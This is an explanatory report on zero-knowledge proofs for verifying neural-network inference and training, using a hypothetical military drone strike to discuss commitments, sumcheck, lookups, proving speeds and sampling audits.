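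After each multiplication the prover has to divide by 32 to get back to the original scale. A field has no division that rounds to a whole number. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes the usual way around this, which is to write the value *v* as

*v* = *qB* + *r*, with *r* between 0 and *B* − 1

Here *B* is 32 and *v* is −60, so *q* is −2 and *r* is 4. Without the condition on *r*, a dishonest prover could claim that *q* is 5 and *r* is 9747. These values are wrong but still satisfy the equation, because 5 × 32 + 9747 = 9907, which equals −60 in this field. The prover therefore has to prove the range of *r* as well as the equation.

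### Committing before the questions

A typical layer multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a proof of the multiplication has to establish that the input is the output of the previous stage, that the product is correct, and that the weights match the committed ones. Image-recognition networks often use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the picture and, like matrix multiplication, compute sums of products.

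The prover runs the rounded model and commits to the intermediate values along with the weights and the image. Proof systems use polynomial commitments for this, because the prover could open the simple commitment H(*r* ‖ *m*) only by revealing everything inside. The prover treats a long list of numbers as the description of a polynomial, commits to it, and can later prove the polynomial's value at a single point.

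Solberg builds such a commitment in two steps. First, an error-correcting code stretches the list to twice its length, so that changing one original number changes a large share of the stretched list. The prover then hashes the entries in small groups, hashes those hashes together, and repeats this until only a few hashes remain. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the prover reveal a few entries without revealing the rest. The verifier checks random entries, and the code ensures that a falsified list has too many faults to escape detection.

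The drone's records would have to be compatible with this scheme. If the console sealed the image with an ordinary SHA-256 hash, the proof would also have to show that the image in the polynomial commitment has that hash. It takes less computation to have the console make a polynomial commitment in the first place.

### Checking a matrix product by hand

Suppose the prover claims that *AB* = *C*, where

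*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 2), and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which is quicker than multiplying *A* by *B*.

- *Br* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- *A*(*Br*) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- *Cr* = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two results agree. If the prover changes the 50 in *C* to 51, *Cr* becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. An unlucky choice such as *r* = (1, 0) would have missed the change, because it multiplies the second column by zero. When the verifier draws the entries of *r* at random from a field of *p* elements, the chance of missing a false product is at most 1 in *p*. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, multiplying them the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million.

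The prover must commit to *C* before the verifier chooses *r*, because a prover who knew *r* in advance could make a false matrix pass. If *r* were going to be (1, 2), for example, the prover could replace the second row of *C*, (43, 50), with (45, 49), since 43 + 2 × 50 and 45 + 2 × 49 both equal 143.

This check alone hides nothing, because the verifier needs all three matrices to carry it out.

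### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to claims about single values. A prover can then use a polynomial commitment to prove those claims without revealing the matrices.

The first step is to turn each matrix into a polynomial. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and define

*C*(*u*, *v*) = (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)·19 + (1 − *u*)*v*·22 + *u*(1 − *v*)·43 + *uv*·50

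When *u* and *v* are 0 or 1, this polynomial equals an entry of the matrix. At other points it combines all four entries, so an error in any of them changes the result almost everywhere. The polynomials for *A* and *B* are defined in the same way.

Say the verifier picks *u* = 2 and *v* = 3. Then *C*(2, 3) = 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100. An entry of a matrix product is a sum over an inner index *k*, and the same rule holds for the polynomials:

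*C*(2, 3) = *A*(2, 0)·*B*(0, 3) + *A*(2, 1)·*B*(1, 3) = 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100

The prover now has to show that this sum really is 100 without giving the verifier the four numbers in it. It replaces the index *k* by a variable *X*. In this example *A*(2, *X*) = 5 + *X* and *B*(*X*, 3) = 8 + 2*X*, so the product is

*g*(*X*) = (5 + *X*)(8 + 2*X*) = 40 + 18*X* + 2*X*²

1. The prover sends the polynomial *g*.
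2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144.
4. The prover shows, by means of the polynomial commitments, that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16. Their product is 144, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who had changed the 50 to 51 would start from the false claim that *C*(2, 3) is 106. It would then have to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 43 + 18*X* + 2*X*². At 4 this polynomial gives 147, but the value computed from the commitments would still be 144. Choosing another polynomial would hardly help, because two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and the prover would escape detection only if the random number were one of them.

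Larger matrices need more rounds. An inner index that runs over 1,024 values takes ten binary digits to write, and each digit gets its own round, which halves the remaining sum. With *n* rounds and polynomials of degree at most *d*, the chance that a false claim survives is at most

*nd* / |F|

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For ten rounds of degree 2 and a field of 2.1 billion elements, this is about one in 100 million. That is too high for a proof that contains many such checks and that a cheat can attempt many times. Solberg therefore keeps the model's numbers in the small field but draws these random numbers from an extension of it with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which brings the bound for the ten rounds down to about 10⁻³⁶.

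In a real network, *A* is usually the output of the previous layer. The proof of that layer then starts from the claim that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and ends with a claim about the layer before it. The whole proof works backwards in this way from the label to the image, producing claims about each layer's weights. The prover shows that these claims are consistent with *c*_W.

### Table lookups for everything else

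Sumcheck works well for sums and products, but ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, which has no natural meaning in a field. Softmax, which turns a network's raw outputs into scores that add up to one, uses exponentials. Proving such functions as equations can take more computation than proving all the matrix products. The prover therefore uses a precomputed table of every allowed input and its output, and proves that each pair in the calculation appears in the table.

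Take a tiny table for ReLU with the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier draws a random number, say 10, and the prover merges each pair (*a*, *b*) into the single number *a* + 10*b*. The table becomes −2, −1, 0, 11, 22. Suppose the network applied ReLU once to −1 and twice to 2. The prover has committed to how often it used each row, and a method called LogUp, which Ulrich Haböck introduced in 2022, compares two sums of fractions:

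1/(*Z* + 1) + 1/(*Z* − 22) + 1/(*Z* − 22) = 1/(*Z* + 1) + 2/(*Z* − 22)

The left side has one term per lookup, and the right side has one term per table row, multiplied by the number of times that row is used. The verifier tests the equation at a random *Z*. If the prover had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 9). No row of the table produces that term, so the two sides would differ for nearly every *Z*. *Certified but Private* (2026) explains that lookups can also prove that a number lies in a given range. The prover can therefore use them to show that the remainder *r* in the division by 32 meets its condition.

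In small fields, LogUp can fail to detect false lookups. If a prover makes the same false lookup exactly *p* times, the terms add up to *p*/(*Z* − 9), and *p* is zero in the field, so the false lookups go undetected. This is a practical concern because a Sable proof for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) contains about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times *p*. Solberg splits them into batches of fewer than *p*.

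### Doing without a live verifier

In the proof described so far, the verifier is present to supply random numbers. This is impractical for a drone unit, and it also limits who will believe the result. If an inspector chose the numbers in private, a third country can't rule out that the inspector and the unit agreed on them beforehand.

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing each challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point. In the matrix example, *r* would come from the hash of the commitments to *A*, *B* and *C*. A cheat who swapped (43, 50) for (45, 49) would have to change the commitment to *C*, which would change the hash and therefore *r*. The exchange becomes a file that anyone can check at any time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such files to auditors, who would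 assess whether the proven facts meet the legal requirements.

A live verifier would see a failed attempt, but a cheat working alone with a hash function can alter a commitment slightly, get new challenges and try again as often as computing power allows. With *Q* attempts, the chance of success grows to roughly *Q* times the original error. Solberg puts Sable's error at 2⁻¹⁰³, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would leave the cheat with a chance of about one in nine trillion. The bound assumes that the hash behaves like a random function and that the challenge depends on every earlier message. Programmers have to get the second condition right, because a cheat can still adjust any value left out of the hash.

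### Hiding the weights

A short proof can still reveal secret information. In the sumcheck example, the verifier learned that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16. Each value gives an equation in the entries of a matrix, and with enough such equations the verifier can solve for the entries.

Solberg calculated how many Sable proofs it would take to reveal a model's weights, which Sable doesn't hide. The prover commits to the weights once, and each proof opens another few hundred random entries of the encoded lists. Half of a list's entries are enough to reconstruct it. After about 19,000 proofs, anyone who had collected them could calculate every weight. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. A force that issued one proof per strike would take a long time to reach 19,000, but one that issued a proof for every label shown to an operator might reach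 it in weeks.

To hide the weights, the prover adds random numbers in two places. It mixes random entries into each list before committing to it, so that an opened entry no longer determines anything about the real data. It also masks the polynomials in the sumcheck. In the example, the prover would first choose a random polynomial, say *s*(*X*) = 7 + 3*X* + 4*X*², commit to it and announce that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 21. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the two run the sumcheck on

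*g*(*X*) + 2*s*(*X*) = 54 + 24*X* + 10*X*²

The values at 0 and 1 are 54 and 88, which add up to 142, or 100 + 2 × 21. The verifier can check the sum as before, but the coefficients 54, 24 and 10 reveal nothing else about *g* because *s* was random. A false *g* still fails because the prover had to fix *s* before learning the multiplier. The values 100, 9 and 16 need similar treatment.

Proof systems with this protection exist for very large models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg reports that FlashProve hides the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, and that its designers had a computer check the mathematical proof of this. The protection is limited to 688,127 batches of proofs per commitment to the weights, so a force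 using FlashProve would need to count its proofs and make a new commitment in time.

### What the verifier knows about the drone strike

If the force published *c*_W when it approved version 4.2, and the console sealed *c*_x at 14:07, a valid proof shows the verifier that version 4.2, applied to the sealed image, outputs "missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. The dates of the commitments matter as much as the proof, because if the force published *c*_W only after the villagers complained, it could have spent the two days training a network to classify this drilling truck as a missile launcher.

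The proof shows that the force has a valid record of version 4.2's computation, but not that the drone ran version 4.2 at 14:07. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the comparable claim about a commercial language model in the same way, as possession of a valid record, whichever processor did the computation. The force could produce the proof a month later on a server in the capital. The proof would be just as valid if the drone had been running version 4.1, as long as version 4.2 gives the same answer. Linking the proof to the drone requires evidence about the drone's own computer.

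Everything else depends on the wording of the statement.

| Left out of the statement | What a dishonest prover could do |
|---|---|
| The commitment to the weights | Use a network that calls everything a missile launcher |
| The commitment to the image | Use a picture of a real missile launcher |
| The contents of the lookup tables | Change what functions such as ReLU do |
| The steps that prepare the image | Crop or brighten the image before the model sees it |
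| For a language model, the rule for when to stop | Cut off an answer before an inconvenient sentence |

The lookup tables are easy to overlook. Solberg warns that the party under scrutiny must never supply the tables' fingerprint, because it would then be choosing their contents. For a military model, the force would have to publish that fingerprint along with *c*_W at approval, and someone outside the unit would have to confirm that the tables are right. Solberg also warns about hidden text, which matters for planning tools built on language models. If the model's operator secretly puts instructions in front of an officer's question, a proof that covers the longer text is still valid, but it shows the model's response to that text and not to the officer's question alone.

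A statement can also be deliberately loose. Song's system checks only random samples of the computation. At its default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the work, measured by computing effort, and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch companies that quietly swap in a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong. A stricter limit of one tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work to prove. Even that would be a poor fit for the drone, because a force covering up a mistake wants to change only one label, and tampering with the last layer of a network might affect far less than a tenth of the work.

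### The rounded model and the deployed model

The proof covers the quantized (rounded) network, but the drone may have been running the floating-point original. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) treats *M*(*x*) = *y* for the original model and *M*_Q(*x*) = *y*_Q for the quantized one as separate statements. It defines the fidelity error as the average difference between the two models' outputs over a set of inputs.

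Proving the floating-point calculation directly would avoid the problem, but Yoon and colleagues found that it could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Floating-point results also depend on the order of additions. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Graphics chips change the order to suit the workload, so the same model can return slightly different scores for the same image, and there is no single correct *y* to prove.

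In Solberg's measurements, the rounded version of a language model with 32 billion parameters picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Two other rounded models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so practical performance can suffer little even when many individual choices differ. Yoon and colleagues tested nine language models and found that rounding the intermediate values did more harm than rounding the weights, and that coarse lookup tables were sometimes worse than either. In several large models, most of the loss came from one table of inverse square roots, and a finer table nearly restored the original quality.

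All of these are language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens at each step. A recogniser with a dozen labels would probably change its answer less often, but a force would have to measure this. An average is also of limited use in a dispute over one image. The threshold for displaying a label was 0.85, so if the floating-point model gave the truck 0.853 and the rounded model used in the proof gives it 0.848, the operator saw a label that the rounded model would not have displayed. An honest force could not then prove what happened.

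One response is to allow a margin, so that the proof passes if the rounded score is within, say, 0.02 of the recorded one. This helps honest forces, but it weakens the link between the decision and the model. Versions 4.1 and 4.2 may well give scores within 0.02 of each other on most images, so a force that had flown with the wrong version could still produce a valid proof for the right one. Song also allows margins, but sets one for each step of the floating-point calculation, at about the size of that step's rounding error. This is much stricter than a margin on the final score, though the sampling still leaves most steps unchecked.

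The better option for a weapon is to deploy the rounded model itself. The recorded score must then match the proved score exactly, and if the record keeps all the digits, a different version is unlikely to produce the same score by accident. Solberg built software that runs Sable's rounded model exactly. It was slightly faster than a common 8-bit format on single requests, and about a fifth slower when generating text for 32 at once. The force would also have to run its approval tests on the rounded model, because results for the floating-point version would describe a different system. Under a policy of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release, it would have to repeat the rounding and the tests for each one.

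## Are the proofs fast enough for military use, and what has been tried?

An armed force could probably prove, days after a strike, how its approved model had labelled one image, but it could not prove every label while the drone was still flying. In the systems that Xia and colleagues reviewed, proving a neural network's calculation takes about 24 to 1,000 times as long as the calculation itself. Some proofs take only 8 milliseconds, but they show only that an output satisfies a rule, not that the approved model produced it.

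### Published speeds

Most recent tests concern language models, which a force might use for planning or for summarising intelligence. Xia and colleagues collected these figures from the developers:

| System | Model and number of parameters | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One A100 graphics processor | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Server processor | 174 tokens a minute |
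| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Server processor | 86 tokens a minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | Server processor | About 0.3 seconds per token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 graphics processor | 53 tokens a second |

The figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the developers used different hardware, rounding, security levels and lengths of text. Still, Attestable's rate is about 20 times zkLLM's for a model more than twice the size, and the test conditions probably don't explain the whole difference. zkLLM's proofs are much smaller, at under 200 kilobytes compared with 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes for Attestable's.

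Attestable is a start-up that announced $20 million of funding in August 2026. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable's system reached 53 tokens a second with Gemma 4 on a single text of about 16,000 tokens. That was the longest text the system could handle, although Gemma 4 accepts up to 256,000 tokens. Checking a proof took between 0.16 and 0.65 seconds. Attestable labels these "alpha results" and doesn't disclose the total proving time, the memory used or the proof system. As of August 12, it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test.

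This leaves open whether Attestable's proofs hide the weights or only show that the calculation was correct. The company calls them zero-knowledge proofs, but outsiders can't confirm what a proof hides without knowing how it works. The benchmark doesn't settle the question because Gemma 4's weights are public, so leaking them would have done no harm. zkLLM keeps the model's parameters private, according to the University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*.

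Xia and colleagues' list does not include FlashProve, the weight-hiding system that Anthropic presented on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the system proves 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model's weights.

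If both figures describe the same test, the hardware would generate roughly 8,000 to 10,000 tokens a second without proofs, which suggests it was serving many requests at once. The 110 tokens a second would then be a combined rate, and an officer might wait longer for one answer than that rate implies. The delay is probably acceptable for a planning tool at a headquarters with mains power and a cable connection.

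Xia and colleagues also ran several systems themselves, with less favorable results. On zkLLM, one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters took 47.8 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. This is nearly twice the time the developers report for a model almost twice the size, though the test used a different version of the A100 and a rewritten release of the code.

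DeepProve was measured at 57 tokens a minute with the 270-million-parameter model, close to the 64 its developers report for the same setting. But that rate leaves out the time DeepProve spends running the rounded model and recording its intermediate values, which was about two-thirds of the total. With this step included, 512 tokens took 1,615 seconds, or 19 tokens a minute. A force comparing products should therefore ask vendors which steps their reported times include.

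### Speeds for image recognition

The drone's target-recognition model is smaller and simpler than these networks, but it has to process far more data. A common test case is VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014. According to noze, zkPyTorch's developers report that their system took 2.2 seconds on a single processor core to prove VGG-16's result for one image, but do not describe how they ran the test. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels.

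A recognition model for aerial video might take images of 640 by 640 pixels, 400 times as many as in a 32 by 32 image. If the proving time grew in proportion, one image would take about 15 minutes. This is a rough estimate, since real networks differ from VGG-16 and most computers have more than one core. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 in an hour, and proving them all would take one core about three years.

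Graphics processors can shorten proving time considerably. BatchZK, one of the systems in Xia and colleagues' review, works on many proofs at once and completes 9.5 a second for a convolutional network. Older systems are much slower. *Hermes' Seal* (Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues, 2026) cites one, vCNN, that needs up to eight hours for a proof.

### Where the time and memory go

AI chips are fast because they multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs use elements of a finite field, which are 31 to 256 bits wide, so each multiplication takes more work, and most proof software doesn't use the parts of the chip that make AI fast. An ordinary run can also discard intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them, but the prover has to keep them, then commit to them and open the commitments.

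The slowest of these steps depends on the system and the input. In the zkLLM tests, opening commitments took the most time for 1,024 tokens, at 36% of the total. For 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model in the finite field took 44% and opening about 26%. As the text gets longer, the work on intermediate values grows, while the work on the weights stays roughly the same.

This suits image recognition fairly well. The weights of version 4.2 don't change between approvals, so the force can commit to them once. The images are all the same size, so the force also knows in advance how much memory a proof will need.

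Memory tends to be a hard limit. With a model of only 270 million parameters, DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of main memory for a text of 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for one of 1,024. On a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, it stopped before committing to the weights, and it ran only on one with 80 gigabytes.

Faster software and special chips have helped less than would be expected from their headline figures. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have sped it up, but the proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some of the changes cancelled out others. A system called Chimera made the sumcheck step about eight times as fast, but the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Only three of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed were tested with a neural network.

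A proof system can also gain speed by leaving out a necessary check. The public version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues modified still accepts a proof after someone has changed the weights, because the code does not tie the weights to the claim. Such a proof would be useless for the drone, however fast, because it would not distinguish version 4.2 from version 4.1.

### Hermes' Seal

Hasan and colleagues consider proofs of a whole network too slow for vehicles in traffic, so their system, Hermes' Seal, proves much less. It attaches a proof to the messages that self-driving cars broadcast to each other. Most of the researchers work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency.

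1. An authority, such as a road-safety regulator, turns a rule into equations. From these it generates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. A car's software detects an object. The car commits to the detection score, its speed and its position, which it keeps private.
3. The car proves that the private values and the public part of the message satisfy the rule. It signs the package, adds a time stamp and broadcasts it.
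4. Any receiver checks the signature and the proof, and discards the message if either fails. The receiver needs no earlier contact with the sender.
5. After an accident, the authority can require the car's owner to open the commitment.

The first test concerned a car approaching a stop sign. The rule requires a minimum detection score, such as 75%, and enough distance to stop. At 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), with a one-second reaction time, the car travels 13.4 metres before braking and 12.2 metres while braking, so it must be at least 25.6 metres from the sign.

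Averaged over 100 runs, making the proof took 8 milliseconds and checking it took 1 millisecond on a computer with a consumer graphics card, while without the card making it took 18 milliseconds and checking it took 3. The proof is about 128 bytes long, but the signature, certificate and public data add to the message.

The proof is fast because its equations cover only a few comparisons and one commitment, and none of the neural network's multiplications. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that a car could feed false but favourable numbers into the proof. To prevent this, they suggest adding a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that could attest that the model ran on the sensor's data.

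Two allied drones could use the same design. One would report a missile launcher to the other and prove that its score was above a shared threshold without revealing the score. If the first drone were hacked, however, it could enter 0.91 for an empty field and still produce a valid proof. In that case, the proof adds little to a signed message with the same content. Its main benefit is tying the message to a sealed value, so the drone's owner can't later show investigators a score of 0.60.

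The published equations also show how easily a rule can go wrong. They accept a car as safe if it is far enough from the sign or if its software has not detected the sign with enough confidence, so a car that misses the sign passes. The speed is meant to be private, but the required stopping distance is public. Anyone who knows the formula, the reaction time and the road's friction can use that distance, 25.6 metres, to calculate the speed, 13.4 metres a second. A military version with the same flaw could reveal a drone's speed to the enemy.

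Anyone relying on the proofs must also trust the authority that creates the keys. The authority makes them from secret random numbers and must then delete those numbers, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Drivers might trust a regulator to delete them, but an ally would have less reason to trust the force whose drones it wants to check. Hasan and colleagues suggest having several parties generate the keys together, or using another proof system that needs no secret setup but usually has larger proofs.

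### Power, memory and radio on a drone

A small drone runs on a battery, its computer is already busy, and the enemy may be jamming its radio link. Suppose the computer has 8 gigabytes of memory and the battery holds 75 watt-hours. DeepProve's smallest test would need more than seven times that memory. A 15-minute proof on a core that draws 10 watts would use 2.5 watt-hours, about 3% of the battery. The drone could spare that much energy for one image, but about 30 proofs would drain the battery even if nothing else used it.

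The radio link rules out some methods altogether. Mystique, a system in which prover and verifier exchange messages, needs more than 1.5 gigabytes of communication to prove one result of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. At an assumed 100 kilobits a second, sending the different kinds of evidence would take this long:

| What the drone sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A hash | 32 bytes | 3 milliseconds |
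| A proof of the kind in Hermes' Seal | 128 bytes | 10 milliseconds |
| A proof for VGG-16 from a system called zkCNN | 300 kilobytes | 24 seconds |
| One uncompressed colour image, 640 by 640 pixels | 1.2 megabytes | 98 seconds |
| Mystique's messages for ResNet-50 | 1.5 gigabytes | 33 hours |

The choice of commitment affects the speed and size of the proof. Xia and colleagues compared several kinds of commitment on one block of a language model. Switching from a method based on elliptic curves to one based on hashes cut the proving time by about a third and the checking time by more than half, but made the proof seven times as large. The switch also changed the finite field, so the comparison is not exact. A force would probably choose the larger, faster proof if a server in the capital produced it, and the smaller one if the proof had to be sent over a weak radio link.

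### Sealing everything and proving a sample

A drone can seal each record when it makes it and leave a server on the ground to produce the proof weeks or months later. Xia and colleagues call this "commit first, prove later" and list it among the field's open problems. The closest system they describe seals intermediate results while a company adapts a model. It slows that work by 11% to 36% and uses trusted hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs for the later checks.

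Running a finished model is easier to seal. The drone only has to keep the image, the label, the score and the model version, because the server can recompute everything in between. The drone must run the rounded model, so that the server gets exactly the same score, and it must store the exact image the model received. Ordinary video compression changes the pixels, and an hour of uncompressed images would fill about 130 gigabytes.

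A polynomial commitment to the image would reduce the work of the later proof, but it takes the drone more computation than a SHA-256 hash. In one test that Xia and colleagues cite, a fast server processor took 463 seconds to commit to 268 million numbers and prove one value. An image of this size has 1.2 million numbers, so the same work might take about two seconds, which is far too long for a camera that takes 30 images a second. The drone would do better to use the hash and leave the extra proving to the server.

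The treaty body, or whoever else is checking, can then ask for proofs of a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records break a rule and it checks *n* of them, the chance that it finds at least one violation is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the records break the rule, a random check of 60 has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one violation. At 15 minutes each, the 60 proofs would take one processor core about 15 hours, compared with three years for every image from an hour's flight. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so 60 is also enough for a year of flights.

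Rare violations need much larger samples. If 1% of the records break the rule, it takes about 300 checks to have the same 95% chance of finding a violation. If a force covers up one strike among 1,000, a sample of 60 will find it only 6% of the time. Sampling therefore suits habitual violations, such as a unit that often flies with an unapproved model. Strikes are far fewer than camera images, so a force could prove them all. Forty strikes in a month would take the same core about ten hours if each needed a proof for one image.

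The calculation assumes that the force sealed all its records, because a sample can't include a record that was never made. The hash chains and counts described earlier help reveal missing records. The treaty body has to choose the sample after receiving the last hash, using random numbers that the force can't predict or influence. A missing or failed proof has to count against the force. Otherwise, the force could blame a broken disk whenever the sample included a bad record.

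Drones that destroy themselves are also a problem here. Even a poor link can carry the hash of the final image, but sending the image itself would take 98 seconds, and the server cannot produce a proof without it. The drone could send only the part of the image around the target, which might be a hundredth of the size. The force could then prove how the model labels that part, provided that the model originally examined it separately.

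### What defence bodies have done

The best-known military work on these methods is SIEVE (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation), a research programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced in 2019. Most practical zero-knowledge proofs at the time concerned fairly small statements about digital payments. DARPA wanted to prove much larger and more complicated statements, of the kind that might matter to the armed forces.

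In 2021 DARPA reported that two contractors, Galois and Trail of Bits, had proved that they knew of software flaws without revealing how to exploit them. Such proofs could be used to warn a vendor or an ally safely, but the work concerned ordinary programs rather than neural networks. DARPA also helped to fund Mystique, which proves the results of neural networks. Its 1.5 gigabytes of messages would be manageable between two data centres, but not for a drone.

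The Pentagon funded research on zero-knowledge proofs through SIEVE, but that is not evidence that any armed force has adopted them. Universities, companies and a civilian agency tested the newer systems on ordinary computers and servers, so their performance figures don't directly measure how a proof system would perform on a drone.

The strength of the evidence for these systems varies widely. Outsiders have run zkLLM and DeepProve and published the results. Hermes' Seal and FlashProve have public code, so others can repeat the tests, but FlashProve is still a prototype and Hermes' Seal has not been shown working between moving vehicles. Attestable's figures come from the company's own announcement. Sealing every record on a drone and proving a sample afterwards remains a proposal, although a force could try it on a training flight with existing hashing software and a server on the ground.

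## Can a proof cover how a model was trained and tested?

A contractor could prove that a finished recognition model reached a certain score on a fixed set of test images, though this would take hours or days of computing. Proving how it trained the model is much harder. Published systems can produce proofs for small adjustments to a large model or for the training of a small one, but proving every step of a large model's training remains impractical. For the drone strike, the contractor could therefore prove more easily that version 4.2 had passed its tests than how it had learned to recognise a missile launcher.

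Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025) surveyed the field in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* and found that most work concerned proofs of inference, while data preparation and training remained underexplored.

### From the data to the approval

| Stage | What a contractor or official could show | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Every training image belongs to a set that the contractor committed to earlier | Whether the images are genuine and the labels correct |
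| Training | Each step followed the declared method and used those images | Whether the method and the images were any good |
| Protecting the data | The contractor limited how much each image could affect the model | Whether the limit was strict enough |
| Testing | The finished model reached a required score on a fixed set of tests | How the model performs in other conditions |
| Approval | An official signed the commitment to this model | Whether the official understood the evidence |

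The contractor can commit to its training data by combining the hashes of all the images in a Merkle tree and publishing the top hash. It has to do this before training, because nobody can reliably work out afterwards whether a model learned from a particular record. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called VFT that builds on such a commitment. Each entry also records the example's source, licence and category. The trainer proves that it took every batch from the committed set and kept each category within a quota. In one simulated audit, medical examples could make up at most 5% of a pass through the data. A military buyer might cap computer-generated images in the same way.

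The trainer would probably assign the categories itself, so a computer-generated image tagged as a photograph would count towards the wrong quota. The commitment is still useful after a mistake, because if investigators suspect that someone planted mislabelled drilling trucks in the training data, the contractor can't quietly remove them.

### Proving each training step

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the software runs the model on some examples, measures the error *L*, and adjusts the weights *W* to reduce it:

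*W*_new = *W* − η∇*L*(*W*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*W*) is a list of how the error changes with each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. A proof has to cover running the model, calculating the gradient and updating the weights. A system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

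Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the work by leaving the original weights unchanged. For a weight matrix *W*, the trainer adjusts two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together can contain only 65,536.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved LoRA fine-tuning steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their system, now called VeriLoRA, took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step on one A100 graphics processor, and each step used a single example. At that rate, proving training on 10,000 examples would take two to four weeks, not counting commitments, which took another 156 to 554 seconds in the tests.

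Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens. Proving one step took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking the proof took 40 seconds, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported checking times under four seconds for every model they tested.

VFT can combine 10,000 of these proofs into one certificate, so an inspector would not have to check them one by one. Combining them takes under nine minutes on four graphics processors, and a laptop can check a final certificate in about 0.2 seconds. Akgül and colleagues report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it's hard to tell whether VFT is faster than VeriLoRA.

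If a contractor adapts a commercial model, either system can prove how the contractor adapted it but not how the commercial developer trained the original. A valid proof also doesn't mean the training was sensible, because a contractor who follows the declared method on badly labelled images will still get a valid proof, even though the model will be bad.

### Replaying the training

Proof-of-learning, which researchers proposed in 2021, takes much less computation because it doesn't use zero-knowledge proofs. The trainer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. As with the sampled drone records, checking 60 random intervals would probably expose a trainer who had faked 5% of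 all intervals, if fakes always fail the comparison.

The verifier has to allow for small floating-point differences, and researchers have shown that someone can construct checkpoints that pass the comparison without doing the claimed training. Xia and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as statistical rather than cryptographic.

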